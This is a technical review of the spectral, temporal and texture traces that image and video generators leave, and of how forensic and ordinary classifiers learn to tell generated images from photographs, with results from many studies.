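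Real photographs encoded and decoded with Stable Diffusion 3.5's VAE had visible peaks, but these were weaker than the peaks in fully generated images. Experiments that use these reconstructions in place of generated images may therefore understate the peaks.

The radial spectra of newer generators also differ from those of photographs. *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* still describes a gap between generated images and training data in 2026. According to Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, the end of the curve has a common shape whether a generator has too much high-frequency energy or too little. In images from GANs, diffusion models, autoregressive models (which build an image piece by piece) and VAE round trips, the power falls and then turns upwards near the end, which it does not do in photographs. They measure this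 uplift as

$$\Delta = \log_{10} S(1) - \min_{\rho \ge \rho_0} \log_{10} S(\rho)$$

where $S(\rho)$ is the radial power at frequency $\rho$, expressed as a fraction of the highest frequency, and $\rho_0$ is the point where the tail begins.

After a round trip through a Stable Diffusion VAE, photographs had an uplift of 0.14, meaning the power at the end of the spectrum was 38% above the minimum. With random weights, the uplift was 0.06. The uplift disappeared when Li and colleagues kept the trained weights but removed the nonlinear functions between layers, which can create frequencies that were not in the input. Eight other autoencoders and similar networks gave consistent results.

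They also report the uplift in generators whose last enlargement doesn't use zero insertion, so replacing zero insertion, which removed most mismatches in Chandrasegaran and colleagues' GANs, may not remove the uplift. But the measure doesn't fully separate the uplift from spectral peaks, because a peak at the highest frequency would also raise the end of the curve.

A generator can leave traces across a whole photograph even when it is used to change only part of it. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports grid-like traces in the spectrum of inpainted images, in which a generator has filled in a selected region. Restoring the original pixels outside that region reduced the spectral difference from real images by a factor of 12 for indoor scenes, by about half for Cityscapes (street photographs common in driving research), and by only 16% for faces. If a developer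 inserts a pedestrian this way and doesn't restore the background, the trace also covers the street, so it is a poor guide to where the pedestrian is.

### Video generators

The spectrum of a video has a third axis, for time. In *Seeing What Matters*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) averaged the spectra of residuals from 150 videos per source. Videos from four generators, Pyramid Flow, Mochi-1, Allegro and NOVA, had peaks along both the spatial and time axes, while real videos had neither. Such peaks would be expected from decoders that upsample in time as well as space. NOVA is autoregressive, so the peaks are not limited to diffusion models.

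Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VAE Rhythm*, found the same trace by another method. A typical video VAE encodes the first frame alone and then compresses each group of four frames together, and the quality of a decoded frame depends on its place in the group. They passed 13-frame windows of each clip through the VAE of Wan2.1, an open video generator, shifting the window by one frame each time. The reconstruction error is lowest when the window's groups line up with those of the original decoder, so in a generated clip the error rises and falls as the window moves. After correcting for the content of each frame, they calculated how much of the variation had the expected period.

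This rhythm was significantly stronger than in real clips for 30 of the 36 generator versions that could be compared properly. The period was four frames for most generators and eight for Kling 3.0 and some LTX models. It was about five for Wan 2.6, which is what a four-frame pattern made at 24 frames per second would become if the video were converted to 30. Gen-2 and Pika had a weaker rhythm than real video.

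Two controls are evidence that the decoder causes the rhythm. Encoding and decoding real clips with a VAE gave them the rhythm, and the score then separated them from their originals with an AUROC of 90%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen generated item scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 50% is chance. With ordinary video re-encoding, the AUROC was about 49%.

*Video as Natural Augmentation* (2026) compares spectra from 1,000 samples per source and finds grid-like patterns for many image generators but more complex, less regular distortions for video generators. *Retrieval-Driven Training-Free AI-Generated Video Attribution* (2026) shows that eight video generators have visibly different residuals, both within and between frames.

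Generated video also appears to change more smoothly over time than real video. In *Detecting AI-Generated Videos with Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), the average temporal frequency of the residuals, weighted by energy, was 3 to 13 times lower for four generators than for the same set of real videos. Some of that gap could come from differences in content or from camera shake.

### Measuring texture

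Texture measurements compare small regions instead of averaging over the whole image. *PatchCraft* (2023) uses the correlation between neighbouring pixels, which in a photograph depends on the sensor and the camera's processing. Most colour sensors record one colour at each pixel and fill in the other two from nearby pixels. In a simplified example, every other value in a row is independent noise, and each value in between is the average of its two neighbours. Adjacent values then have a correlation of 0.71, whatever the scene.

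*PatchCraft* compares the richly textured regions of an image with the smooth ones. Correlations between pixels are very similar in both regions of a photograph but differ in generated images, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of imitating rich texture. *Fractal Characterization of Low-Correlation Signals in AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that generated images differ from photographs mainly in background texture and fine noise, and argues that generators mostly learn the features of the main object. The two accounts overlap only partly, because a background can be smooth.

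VAE round trips allow a better-controlled comparison. Sun and colleagues compared 1,500 real clips with their reconstructions and found less fine detail in 98% of the reconstructions and less noise in 95%, while six other simple image statistics barely changed. This overall loss of detail is compatible with the uplift Li and colleagues reported, which concerns only the shape of the spectrum at its very end.

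### Resizing, cropping and compression

Developers rarely train on generated images without altering them first. Shrinking an image multiplies the frequency of every pattern, in cycles per pixel, by the same factor. Many classifiers take inputs of 224 by 224 pixels, so an image 1024 pixels wide shrinks by a factor of 4.6. A peak at 1/8 cycle per pixel would move to 0.57, which is above the maximum of 0.5. Good resizing software filters out such a peak, but without that filtering it would reappear at 0.43. A peak at 1/16 would move to 0.29 and could survive, as could a peak at 1/8 in an image only 512 pixels wide. Whether a downstream model receives a given peak may therefore depend on how the preprocessing code resizes the image.

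Sun and colleagues measured how resizing affects the four-frame rhythm that a VAE round trip leaves in real clips. At the original resolution, the median share of variation at the four-frame period was 0.64. It fell to 0.33 when they scanned the clips at about half the resolution, and at about a third it approached the 0.18 of real video. Enlarging the clips again did not restore the rhythm.

Cropping doesn't change a pattern's frequency, but it changes where the pattern starts. Random crops would therefore make a pattern that repeats every eight pixels cancel in an average of residuals, though not in an average of power spectra. Cropping also lowers a peak's power relative to the noise, to a sixteenth if the crop keeps a sixteenth of the pixels.

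Removing frames from the start of a video is similar to cropping. When Sun and colleagues cut the first two frames, the rhythm moved by two positions. A score that required the original position fell to an AUROC of 21%, while one that ignored position stayed at 67%.

JPEG compression weakens the traces that generators leave, and the eight-pixel grid it adds can mask them. Corvi and colleagues found that strong compression completely hid the generator's pattern in the autocorrelations of Stable Diffusion images. Mandelli and colleagues used only uncompressed images for this reason. The uplift at the end of the radial spectrum survives compression better. Li and colleagues could still see it at JPEG quality 60, although the energy there was lower.

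The 2022 study by Corvi and colleagues indirectly measured the combined effect of random cropping, resizing to 200 by 200 pixels and JPEG compression at qualities from 65 to 100. After this processing, the AUROC of a forensic detector that relied on image spectra fell from 99.2% to 48.5% on images from ProGAN, the generator in its training data. The first figure may be too favourable because only the real images in that test were compressed. Two other forensic detectors still separated the processed real and generated images almost perfectly, so the processing had not removed every difference between them.

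Video compression is usually harsher. Corvi and colleagues showed in 2025 that H.264, a common video format, removed most of the spatial peaks and all of the temporal ones from Open-Sora Plan videos. It also added horizontal and vertical peaks to both real and generated videos, but peaks along the diagonals survived. In 100 real videos encoded and decoded with a VAE, the largest relative changes were also at medium to high diagonal frequencies, and they remained after compression.

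The rhythm that Sun and colleagues measured also survives moderate compression, since they re-encoded every clip before scanning it. The two results are compatible because uneven quality within a group of frames does not always produce a peak at one temporal frequency.

### How visible a trace is in one image

Averaging a thousand images can reveal a trace that is faint in each one, but a downstream model usually has to decide from a single image or clip. Mandelli and colleagues scored single images by applying a filter that keeps fine detail, then averaging the strength of the spectrum at the positions where eight-pixel patterns would produce peaks. They set the threshold so that 5% of a separate set of real images exceeded it. The table gives the share of generated images above that threshold and, from Sun and colleagues, the share of video clips whose rhythm was stronger than in 95% of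 real clips.

| Generator | Output | Share above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | Images | 100% |
| DALL-E 3 | Images | 99% |
| Flux.1 | Images | 64% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Images | 54% |
| Starry AI | Images | 30% |
| Wan2.1 | Video | 96% |
| Sora | Video | 72% |
| Kling 3.0 | Video | 50% |
| Veo 3.1 | Video | 14% |
| Gen-2 | Video | 0% |

The share of images above the threshold depends on the measurement as well as the generator. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, it was 59% with an eight-pixel grid and 97% with a 16-pixel one. Wan2.1's share is high partly because the scan used Wan2.1's own VAE. The image score may also respond to features other than peaks. After Mandelli and colleagues erased the peak frequencies, only about 1% of Midjourney images exceeded the threshold, but 81% of Flux 1.1 Pro images still did.

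A trace that is invisible in one image's spectrum may still be detectable by comparing the image with a known pattern. *Ghosts Beneath Textures* (2026) correlates the texture trace of a single image with the average pattern of a candidate generator, calculated without that image. Suppose a 256 by 256 image contains a pattern of eight-by-eight tiles whose standard deviation is 2% of the random noise's. If the pattern's energy is spread evenly over its 63 possible frequencies, each peak has only about 40% of the noise's power at that frequency and will not stand out. But the correlation of the whole image with the known pattern would on average be five standard deviations above chance. A network that had learned the pattern from many training images could in principle detect it in the same way.

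## Classifiers trained to tell real images from generated ones

To test whether a network can detect a generator's traces, researchers train a forensic detector to tell real photographs from the generator's output, then measure its accuracy on new images. High accuracy is easy to get but hard to interpret, because the network will use any difference between the photographs and the generated images, including differences unrelated to the generator.

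### Near-perfect accuracy on matched images

For the main tests in *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024), You, Zhang and colleagues used ImageNet photographs and images generated by diffusion models trained on ImageNet, which kept the subjects and image sizes much the same across the two sets. Each set had 100,000 images for training and 50,000 for testing. The team compared ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T, a newer CNN, and ViT-S, a small vision transformer.

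| Sets to separate | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sets from the same generator (EDM) | 50.67% | 50.14% | 50.44% |
| ImageNet and U-ViT-H/2, 256 pixels | 99.95% | 99.89% | 98.06% |
| ImageNet and EDM2-XXL, 512 pixels | 99.73% | 86.44% | 95.15% |
| U-ViT-H/2 and DiT-XL/2 | 99.66% | 97.59% | 86.13% |
| EDM2-XS and EDM2-XXL | 74.91% | 57.35% | 59.57% |
| COCO and three text-to-image generators (four classes) | 93.45% | 85.13% | 83.53% |

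The classifiers should be unable to separate two sets of images from the same generator, and they do score about 50% on such pairs. This control rules out faults in the evaluation, such as an overlap between training and test images. It cannot detect differences in how photographs and generated images were processed, because it includes no photographs. ImageNet photographs are mostly JPEG files, and You and colleagues describe no step that gives the generated images a similar compression history. Some of the accuracy against ImageNet could therefore come from compression. But the photographs' compression cannot explain why ResNet-50 almost always distinguished U-ViT-H/2 images from DiT-XL/2 images, since both sets are generated.

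The four-class test used photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with captions, and images that PixArt-α, SDXL and Playground v2.5 generated from those captions. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy. ResNet-50 reached 93.45% with only 10,000 training images per source. Even if it recognised every photograph, it must have assigned at least 91% of the generated images to the right generator. With 5,000 training images per source, it still reached 88.28% overall.

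In the test against U-ViT-H/2, 50,000 images per class were enough for more than 99.5% accuracy. Very small images are harder to classify. On the 32-by-32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 with random initial weights separated photographs from EDM's images with only 56% accuracy, but one that started from ImageNet weights reached 96%. The images therefore contained a detectable difference, but 50,000 examples per class were not enough for the randomly initialized network to learn to detect it reliably.

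Training against a discriminator doesn't remove the difference either. A ResNet-50 classifier distinguished images generated by StyleGAN-XL, a large GAN, from ImageNet photographs with 99.69% accuracy. You et al. explain that a GAN's discriminator has to keep up with a changing generator, while their classifier learns from a fixed set of images.

High accuracy does not mean that the difference is large. If $p_r(x)$ is the probability of image $x$ among real images and $p_g(x)$ its probability among generated ones, the ideal classifier gives $x$ a probability of being real of

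$$C^*(x) = \frac{p_r(x)}{p_r(x) + p_g(x)}$$

when both classes are equally common. Its accuracy depends only on how much the two distributions overlap. Suppose that one corner pixel had an even brightness value in every photograph and an odd value in every generated image. The ideal classifier would never make a mistake, although the two sets would look identical and a model trained on either might behave the same.

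You and colleagues also had 19 graduate students in machine learning judge 32 pairs of images in each of three tests, with zooming allowed. The students were close to guessing when they had to tell U-ViT-H/2 from DiT-XL/2, which was easy for the classifiers. With EDM2-XS and EDM2-XXL, the smallest and largest models of one family, the students did about as well as the classifiers, for which this was the hardest pair. However, the EDM2 test asked students to choose the higher-quality image instead of naming its source. Still, the pattern makes sense if classifiers mainly detect traces of a generator's design, since the two EDM2 models share an architecture and a training method, even though the larger one makes better images (an FID of 1.81 compared with 2.91).

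### Small crops and narrow frequency bands

You et al. cut out the centre of each image and trained a new ResNet-50 on the crops alone. It distinguished real ImageNet images from those generated by U-ViT-H/2 with 99.97% accuracy on 32 by 32 pixel crops and 99.78% on 16 by 16 crops. A 16 by 16 crop covers 1/256 of the image and rarely shows a recognisable object. Random crops of 64 by 64 pixels gave 99.97%, so the cue isn't confined to the centre. Visible errors such as the wrong number of fingers or an impossible shadow could not explain these results.

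A very faint fixed pattern could not produce these results either. The tile pattern with 2% of the noise's standard deviation is five standard deviations above chance in a 256 by 256 image, but would be only 0.3 above chance in a 16 by 16 crop. The best classifier using only that pattern would be right about 56% of the time. To reach 99.78%, the pattern would need roughly a third of the noise's standard deviation. The network must therefore have used a strong pattern or some other local property, such as the noise itself or the texture. A leftover difference in compression would also be visible in crops this small.

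The team then trained ResNet-50 on images filtered to different frequency bands. Accuracy was high in every band except the lowest, which kept only frequencies up to 10 cycles across the 256 pixels, or waves longer than about 26 pixels. It was high even when the filter removed everything up to 100 cycles in both directions, leaving only the finest detail. You and colleagues conclude that the generator had learned the coarse structure of photographs well but the finer detail less well.

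Accuracy was also high in the band from 10 to 30 cycles. A fixed pattern that repeats every eight pixels only has energy at multiples of 32 cycles in a 256-pixel image, so this band contains none of its peaks. The classifier could therefore reach high accuracy without these peaks, although it may well have used them when they were available. With EDM2-XS and EDM2-XXL, ResNet-50 did not exceed 59% accuracy on any single band.

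### From ProGAN to unseen generators

You et al. tested classifiers on the same generators that had supplied the training images. People investigating online images usually don't know which generator to expect, so most forensic research tests whether a detector also works on generators absent from its training data.

In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019), Sheng-Yu Wang, Oliver Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 362,000 photographs and as many images from a single GAN architecture, ProGAN. They used 20 versions of ProGAN, each of which produced a different category of object, and blurred and compressed training images at random. Their test collection covered 11 generators built from convolutional networks but no diffusion models. The classifier transferred well to architectures it had not seen. It even worked on StyleGAN2, which came out at about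 the same time, according to *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot...for now* (2021).

Gragnaniello and colleagues retested this classifier and found that its success depended on the measure. A forensic detector gives each image a score and compares it with a threshold to decide whether the image is real or generated. By AUROC, which needs no threshold, several methods did well on unseen GANs. But a new generator can shift all the scores, so that a threshold chosen on ProGAN images no longer separates real images from generated ones well. At the standard threshold, accuracy was 99.3% on ProGAN but 71.5% on StyleGAN2 and 59.2% on BigGAN, at a resolution of 256 by 256 pixels.

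Gragnaniello and colleagues greatly improved accuracy by removing the step in ResNet-50's first layer that normally halves the resolution. Accuracy on BigGAN rose to 93.5% and was above 90% for every generator in the test. Halving the size of the test images, however, had what they call "catastrophic effects". Both results suggest that the cues that transferred between GANs were mostly in the finest detail.

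Forensic detectors trained on GAN images often miss images from diffusion models. In *Present and Future Generalization of Synthetic Image Detectors*, Bernabeu-Pérez, Lopez-Cuena and Garcia-Gasulla (2024) trained five classifiers, each on COCO photographs and images from one commercial or open generator. Each classifier recognised at least 97% of test patches from its own generator. For other generators, the share ranged from 18%, for a classifier trained on Midjourney 1 and 2 and tested on early versions of Stable Diffusion, to 97%, for one trained on DALL-E 3 and tested on Midjourney 5 and 6.

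Release date mattered more than brand for transfer. Transfer between DALL-E 3 and the later Midjourney versions was above 90% in both directions, but transfer between early and later Midjourney versions was only 52% to 63%. This is consistent with the difficulty of separating two EDM2 models, because successive products with the same name need not share a design.

Bernabeu-Pérez and colleagues then trained one network on all five sources, with random blur, compression and brightness changes. It recognised 97% of images from Flux.1 and 95% from Stable Diffusion 3, neither of which was in its training data, but only 53% from Firefly and 20% from DALL-E 2. The network correctly labelled 94% of the photographs in Flickr30k, a standard collection, but only 27% of 121 photographs that the team gathered from Reddit and Flickr. A forensic detector's success on a new generator can therefore come partly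 from a tendency to label unfamiliar images as generated.

In a 2025 study, Mandelli and colleagues tested seven published forensic detectors on uncompressed images from eight recent generators, using the thresholds the detectors' developers had set. On average, the best detector flagged 99.8% of the images and the worst 21%. These rates don't include false alarms on photographs, so they may make some detectors look more accurate than they are. These results suggest that detectors can work on new generators, but we can't assume that a particular detector will work on a particular generator.

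### JPEG compression and image size

A forensic detector can also fail on a new generator because it never learned generator traces. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, examined six forensic research datasets and found that in all of them most of the photographs had been JPEG files, while the generated images were in PNG, a lossless format. In most of the datasets, the photographs also varied in size while the generated images did not.

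Grommelt and colleagues studied GenImage, which pairs ImageNet photographs with images from eight generators. ResNet-50 classifiers, each trained on one generator, had near-perfect accuracy on images from that generator. But when the researchers compressed the generated test images, even at the high JPEG quality of 95, the classifiers labelled many of them as real, and average accuracy over all pairs of training and test generators dropped to 54%. The classifier trained on BigGAN labelled every compressed BigGAN image as real.

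Compression could have destroyed the generators' traces, so the team also compressed photographs, which have no such traces. A classifier trained on Midjourney images labelled 80.4% of uncompressed face photographs from FFHQ as real. That share rose to 94.8% after JPEG compression at quality 95 and to 100% at quality 60, as we would expect if the classifier had partly learned to recognise compression.

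Image size works as a cue because preprocessing resizes images to fit ResNet-50's input of 224 by 224 pixels, and resizing leaves its own marks. A photograph 450 pixels wide shrinks to about half its width, while a BigGAN image 128 pixels wide is enlarged. Even with compression equalised, the classifier trained on BigGAN made most of its errors on photographs with a side of 100 to 150 pixels. The classifiers trained on ADM, whose images are 256 pixels wide, and Midjourney, whose images are 1024 pixels wide, each did worse on photographs close to its own generator's image size.

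Grommelt and colleagues then built a fairer training set for three generators with 512-pixel images. They kept only photographs with a JPEG quality of 96 and sides of 450 to 550 pixels, compressed the generated images at the same quality, and balanced the ImageNet classes. This left 75,000 of about 320,000 training images. Despite the smaller training set, average accuracy across all eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a transformer. The comparison if anything understates the gain, because the team also compressed the generated test images for the new classifiers, which made the test harder. However, accuracy fell by about 7 points when a classifier trained on Stable Diffusion was tested on Wukong. The two generators make images of the same size, which had probably inflated the earlier result.

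Removing the compression difference improved transfer, which is odd because every part of GenImage has the same difference, so the cue should have helped on every generator. Grommelt and colleagues offer two explanations. Without the easy cue, the classifier may learn more robust generator traces. Or, since diffusion models can reproduce the compression artefacts of their training photographs, the original classifier may have learned to tell real JPEG artefacts from one generator's imitation of them, which would not help much with another generator.

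Other researchers now check for this problem. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024), for example, reports results separately for compressed and uncompressed photographs and finds that some earlier methods behave inconsistently between the two.

### Training pairs with the same content

Matching file formats still leaves differences in subject and style. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, show that these differences can greatly affect a detector's accuracy. They tested existing forensic detectors on DALL-E 3 images made to resemble either RAISE, a collection of uncompressed photographs, or COCO. One detector, RINE, classified most of the images correctly for one collection and incorrectly for the other, although DALL-E 3 generated both sets.

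One remedy for shortcut learning is to make each generated training image from a real one. One study compared several ways to do this, starting from about 51,500 COCO photographs, and tested the resulting detectors on images from seven generators and from three social networks. All the versions used random blur and JPEG compression, so compression was unlikely to be the detectors' main cue.

Images generated from text prompts that described the photographs matched them least closely. Training on these pairs gave an average AUROC of 93.5% but an accuracy of only 61.9% at the fixed threshold. Training on VAE round trips raised the accuracy to 80.7%. The decoder's traces alone were enough for this forensic detector to classify SDXL and Midjourney images almost perfectly, but its accuracy was only 64.0% on Flux.1 and 52.2% on DALL-E 2, which is close to guessing.

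Guillaro and colleagues also passed each photograph through Stable Diffusion 2.1, using the photograph itself as a guide, so that the result contained traces of the diffusion steps as well as the decoder. This alone made little difference, and average accuracy was 81.4%. Accuracy rose to 92.2% when they added inpainted versions, in which the generator replaced an object or its surroundings, and to 96.4% with the fullest set of inpainted images. Adding the simpler kind of inpainted images to the round trips raised accuracy to only 83.9%. Mixing training images by standard methods lowered accuracy slightly, from 81.4% to 78.6%, so the gain from inpainting did not come from extra variety as such.

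The team attributes the advantage of the diffusion steps to subtle errors at lower frequencies. That fits the band tests by You and colleagues and the expectation that errors in a latent appear at the middle frequencies of the finished image.

Classifiers may still miss images from generators they were not trained on. Guillaro and colleagues report 99.6% accuracy on Midjourney images from a dataset published in 2023. When Mandelli and colleagues ran the same group's forensic detector on a newer set of Midjourney images, it flagged only 63% of them.

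### Removing the spectral peaks

Mandelli and colleagues tested whether forensic detectors rely on spectral peaks, the best-known traces of generators, by erasing the peaks from images. They calculated each image's Fourier transform, set it to zero in small discs around every multiple of 1/8 cycle per pixel in both directions, and converted the result back to pixels. They left the average brightness unchanged. A second version used multiples of 1/16, which removes the same discs and about three times as many others.

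If a forensic detector depends on the peaks, it should miss many more generated images afterwards. The table gives the average relative change for five of the seven forensic detectors, because the other two already missed too many generated images before the change. It leaves out generators on which the five had flagged fewer than 70% of the original images. The last two rows are for the simple score that measures only the energy at the peak positions.

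| Forensic detector | Peaks at multiples of 1/8 removed | Peaks at multiples of 1/16 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Corvi and colleagues, 2022 | −45% | −51% |
| Guillaro and colleagues | −11% | −26% |
| DE-FAKE | −2% | −9% |
| Mandelli and colleagues' own, 2024 | −1% | −6% |
| RINE | +2% | 0% |
| Peak score, 8-pixel grid | −83% | −83% |
| Peak score, 16-pixel grid | −69% | −97% |

On average, four of the five networks kept most of their detections, but some losses on individual generators were large. The forensic detector by Guillaro and colleagues lost 46% of its detections on Flux.1 images with the first mask and 83% with the second. The detector by Corvi and colleagues lost 98% on Flux.1 with the first mask but none on images from DALL-E 3, Leonardo AI or Starry AI. Reliance on peaks therefore varies with both the generator and the network. The larger losses with the second mask are harder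 to interpret because that mask also erases more ordinary image content.

Mandelli and colleagues suggest that the effects are small because the detectors were trained with random compression. This puts JPEG's eight-pixel grid in both real and generated images, so training encourages the network to ignore such patterns. If they are right, forensic detectors would be a poor guide to other models, many of which train without heavy compression.

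The team repeated the test on photographs that had been encoded and decoded by a VAE. Corvi and colleagues' forensic detector again lost about a third of its detections, but three others, including the one by Guillaro and colleagues, flagged more images after the peaks were removed. If the peaks served only as evidence of generation, removing them could not have increased detections. The mask may leave a trace of its own that looks generated to some networks. Applying the mask to untouched photographs would test this, but the paper does not report doing so. Such a trace could also have concealed some dependence on peaks in the main experiment.

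A simple score can therefore tell real images from generated ones using the peaks alone, but most of the networks had other cues. The results for small crops and for the band from 10 to 30 cycles suggest that these cues include noise, texture and errors at middle frequencies. None of the experiments changed just one of these properties, so it remains unclear how much each contributes.

### From forensic detectors to other tasks

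These results are strong evidence that a network can learn to detect differences between generated images and photographs when trained on a few thousand to tens of thousands of examples. They do not show that a model trained for another task uses those differences.

One experiment by You and colleagues comes closer to the question because it uses networks with no forensic training. MAE learns to fill in missing patches of an image, and MoCo v3 learns to match altered versions of the same image. Both had trained only on ImageNet photographs. You and colleagues froze each network and trained a single linear layer on its outputs to separate ImageNet photographs from images generated by U-ViT-H/2. The layer reached 91.65% accuracy with MAE and 77.38% with MoCo v3. On the four-class test with COCO, both reached around 91%.

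A single linear layer can therefore tell real images from generated ones using features learned for other purposes. A bird classifier built on such features has access to the trace from the start, although it need not use it. MAE did better than MoCo v3 with ImageNet images, even though You and colleagues point out that MoCo v3 is better at recognising ImageNet objects. Learning to fill in missing pixels, as MAE does, may preserve more fine detail than learning to match altered images, as MoCo v3 does, so the choice of pretrained network could affect how easily a downstream model can detect a trace.

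You and colleagues also used generated images to train classifiers for an ordinary task, recognising the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They used EDM to generate as many images as there are training photographs, then either replaced a growing share of the photographs with generated images or added the generated images to the full set. Accuracy on real test images fell steadily as they replaced more photographs, but generally rose when they added generated images instead. The effects were small, since their graph spans only 97% to 99%.

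Results were similar with only four labelled images per class and many unlabelled ones. Replacing the photographs with generated images raised the error rate from 4.90% to 5.94% for the FreeMatch method and from 4.97% to 5.85% for the FlexMatch method. Adding generated images to the photographs lowered FreeMatch's error to 4.68%, but the uncertainty was 0.17 points, so that gain may be partly chance.

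You et al. attribute the losses to the mismatch their forensic tests found between the two distributions. That explanation is plausible, but it is too general to show that the traces were responsible. Replacing photographs with generated images changes the fine detail of the training set, but it also changes the variety of the images and probably adds some objects that don't match their labels. Any of these changes could account for a loss of one percentage point. EDM's traces were present in all ten classes, so they could not serve as a shortcut for telling the classes apart.

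## Experiments where one class is generated and the other is real

If a developer generates the images for one class and uses camera images for the other, the generator's trace can reveal an image's class, unlike in You and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. A model can then label every training image correctly just by telling generated images from real ones, which forensic research shows is easy.

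### Security labels with a tamper pattern

Wimmer, Söllinger and Uhl (2024), in *The Risk of Image Generator-Specific Traces in Synthetic Training Data*, studied anti-counterfeiting labels from the company Authentic Vision, each of which has a hologram with a unique random pattern. Peeling a label off exposes a diagonal grid called the VOID pattern, and a label showing this pattern no longer counts as genuine. The team had 289,309 phone scans, each marked as authentic or tampered, and 43,517 images of the same labels taken in the factory. They set aside about a tenth of the labels for testing, which gave a test set of 26,990 authentic and 2,448 tampered scans, all real.

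Two generators learned to turn a factory image into a realistic phone scan. BicycleGAN is a GAN that also takes eight random numbers as input, so the same label can produce scans with different lighting and reflections. Palette is a diffusion model, used here on 128 by 128 pixel crops. The team trained each generator once on authentic scans and once on tampered ones, then made 50,000 images with each of the four resulting models.

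The downstream model was EfficientNet-B0, a small CNN pretrained on ImageNet and then trained to recognise the VOID pattern. Both classes appeared equally often during training. The table shows the percentage of real test scans the model classified correctly, averaged over five training runs. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on the two classes. The original image size is 165 by 189 pixels.

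| Authentic training images | Tampered training images | Image size | Authentic scans correct | Tampered scans correct | Balanced accuracy, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 128 × 128 | 99% | 84% | 91% |
| Real | Real | Original | 100% | 83% | 91% |
| BicycleGAN | BicycleGAN | 128 × 128 | 99% | 69% | 83% |
| BicycleGAN | BicycleGAN | Original | 99% | 63% | 81% |
| Palette | Palette | 128 × 128 | 88% | 73% | 81% |
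| BicycleGAN | Real | 128 × 128 | 12% | 98% | 56% |
| BicycleGAN | Real | Original | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Palette | Real | 128 × 128 | 42% | 96% | 76% |

When the classifier was trained with BicycleGAN images as the authentic class and real images as the tampered class, it called nearly every real scan tampered. With BicycleGAN images in both classes, it had recognised 99% of real authentic scans, but the figure fell to 12% for the smaller images and 0% for the larger ones when real tampered images replaced the generated ones. Poor image quality cannot explain the drop, because adding real images should have improved the training set. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to separate real images from generated ones, and it is hard to think of another explanation. They could have checked this directly by testing whether the same classifier called generated images of tampered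 labels authentic, but they tested only on real scans.

The Palette result is less certain because the published figures are inconsistent. The averages for the two classes, 42% and 96%, give a balanced accuracy of 69%, but the published value is 76%. The standard deviations, 0.00 for authentic scans and 0.01 for tampered ones, also cannot produce the 0.05 given for balanced accuracy. Compared with generating both classes, mixing real and generated classes lowered balanced accuracy by 12 points if 69% is right and by 5 points if 76% is right.

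The training sets with two generated classes also contained a possible shortcut, because a different model had made each class. Wimmer and colleagues compared the average spectra of generated and real scans and found a different pattern for each of the four models. A network that had learned only to tell the two models apart would have had to guess on real scans, but balanced accuracy was 81% to 83%, so the network must have learned a good deal about the VOID pattern itself. The two models share an architecture, so they may have been harder to tell apart than a generator and a camera, as the EDM2 models were in You and colleagues' tests. The shortcut could still explain part of the gap to 91%. For BicycleGAN, another, simpler reason is that it never produced labels with the pattern on only a small part, as some real tampered labels have.

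### What the classifier could have used

Compared with the real scans, BicycleGAN's images had a distinct grid in their spectra and were blurrier at the level of single pixels. Some of the blur may come from resizing, because the team enlarged the scans to 256 by 256 pixels to train BicycleGAN and shrank its output afterwards. They describe no such resizing for the real scans in the classifier's training set. Grommelt and colleagues found that resizing alone can give a forensic detector a cue, so it could have given this classifier one too. Palette's images did not need this resizing and its failure was milder, although the two generators also differ in many other ways.

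Palette's model for tampered labels had also memorised some of its training images. For several factory images, it produced scans with the VOID pattern in the same place as in the real scans. All 50,000 generated tampered scans came from 1,000 factory images, so this set was less varied than the real one. The lack of variety may have lowered accuracy when Palette generated both classes, but it cannot explain why the mixed sets failed, because their tampered scans were real.

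Wimmer and colleagues then tried to remove the fingerprints with two methods that other researchers had developed to hide generated images from forensic detectors. One subtracts the average difference between the spectra of generated and real images from every generated image. The other removes spectral peaks. With BicycleGAN images as the authentic class and real tampered scans as the other, the share of authentic scans classified correctly rose from 12% to 20% with the first method and fell to 3% with the second.

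This is little evidence of whether the classifier relied on the fingerprints, because they were still there and the spectra of the treated images had hardly changed. The method for removing peaks also altered colour and brightness, and may have created new cues. When BicycleGAN generated both classes, this treatment reduced the share of tampered scans that the classifier recognised from 69% to 14%. The corresponding Palette results for the mixed sets are unusable because the published rows are identical to those for BicycleGAN, including the standard deviations.

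The experiment is therefore good evidence that a network trained for an ordinary task can base its decisions on the difference between real and generated images, but weak evidence that spectral peaks were the part of that difference the network relied on. Wimmer and colleagues say only that the fingerprint is probably one of the reasons.

### One real class among nine generated ones

Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, tested nearly the reverse arrangement. They started with a copy of CIFAR-10 generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. Models trained on it did especially badly on real frogs, so the team replaced the generated frogs with photographs and kept the other nine classes generated.

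ResNet-50's recall for frogs (the share of real frogs it recognised) rose by 92 percentage points, but its precision (the share of images it labelled "frog" that were frogs) fell by 52 points. Recall for each of the other nine classes fell by 8 to 33 points. Averaged over the ten classes, recall was about 8 points lower than before, although the training set now contained more photographs. MobileNetV2, a small CNN, and a vision transformer changed in the same way.

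Before the replacement, MobileNetV2's F1 score for frogs, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.12. The replacement raised F1 by 0.20 and recall by 0.91, and lowered precision by 0.42. These figures imply that recall rose to about 98% and precision fell to about 19%. The test set has 1,000 photographs per class, so the network must have labelled roughly 4,000 of the 9,000 photographs from other classes as frogs.

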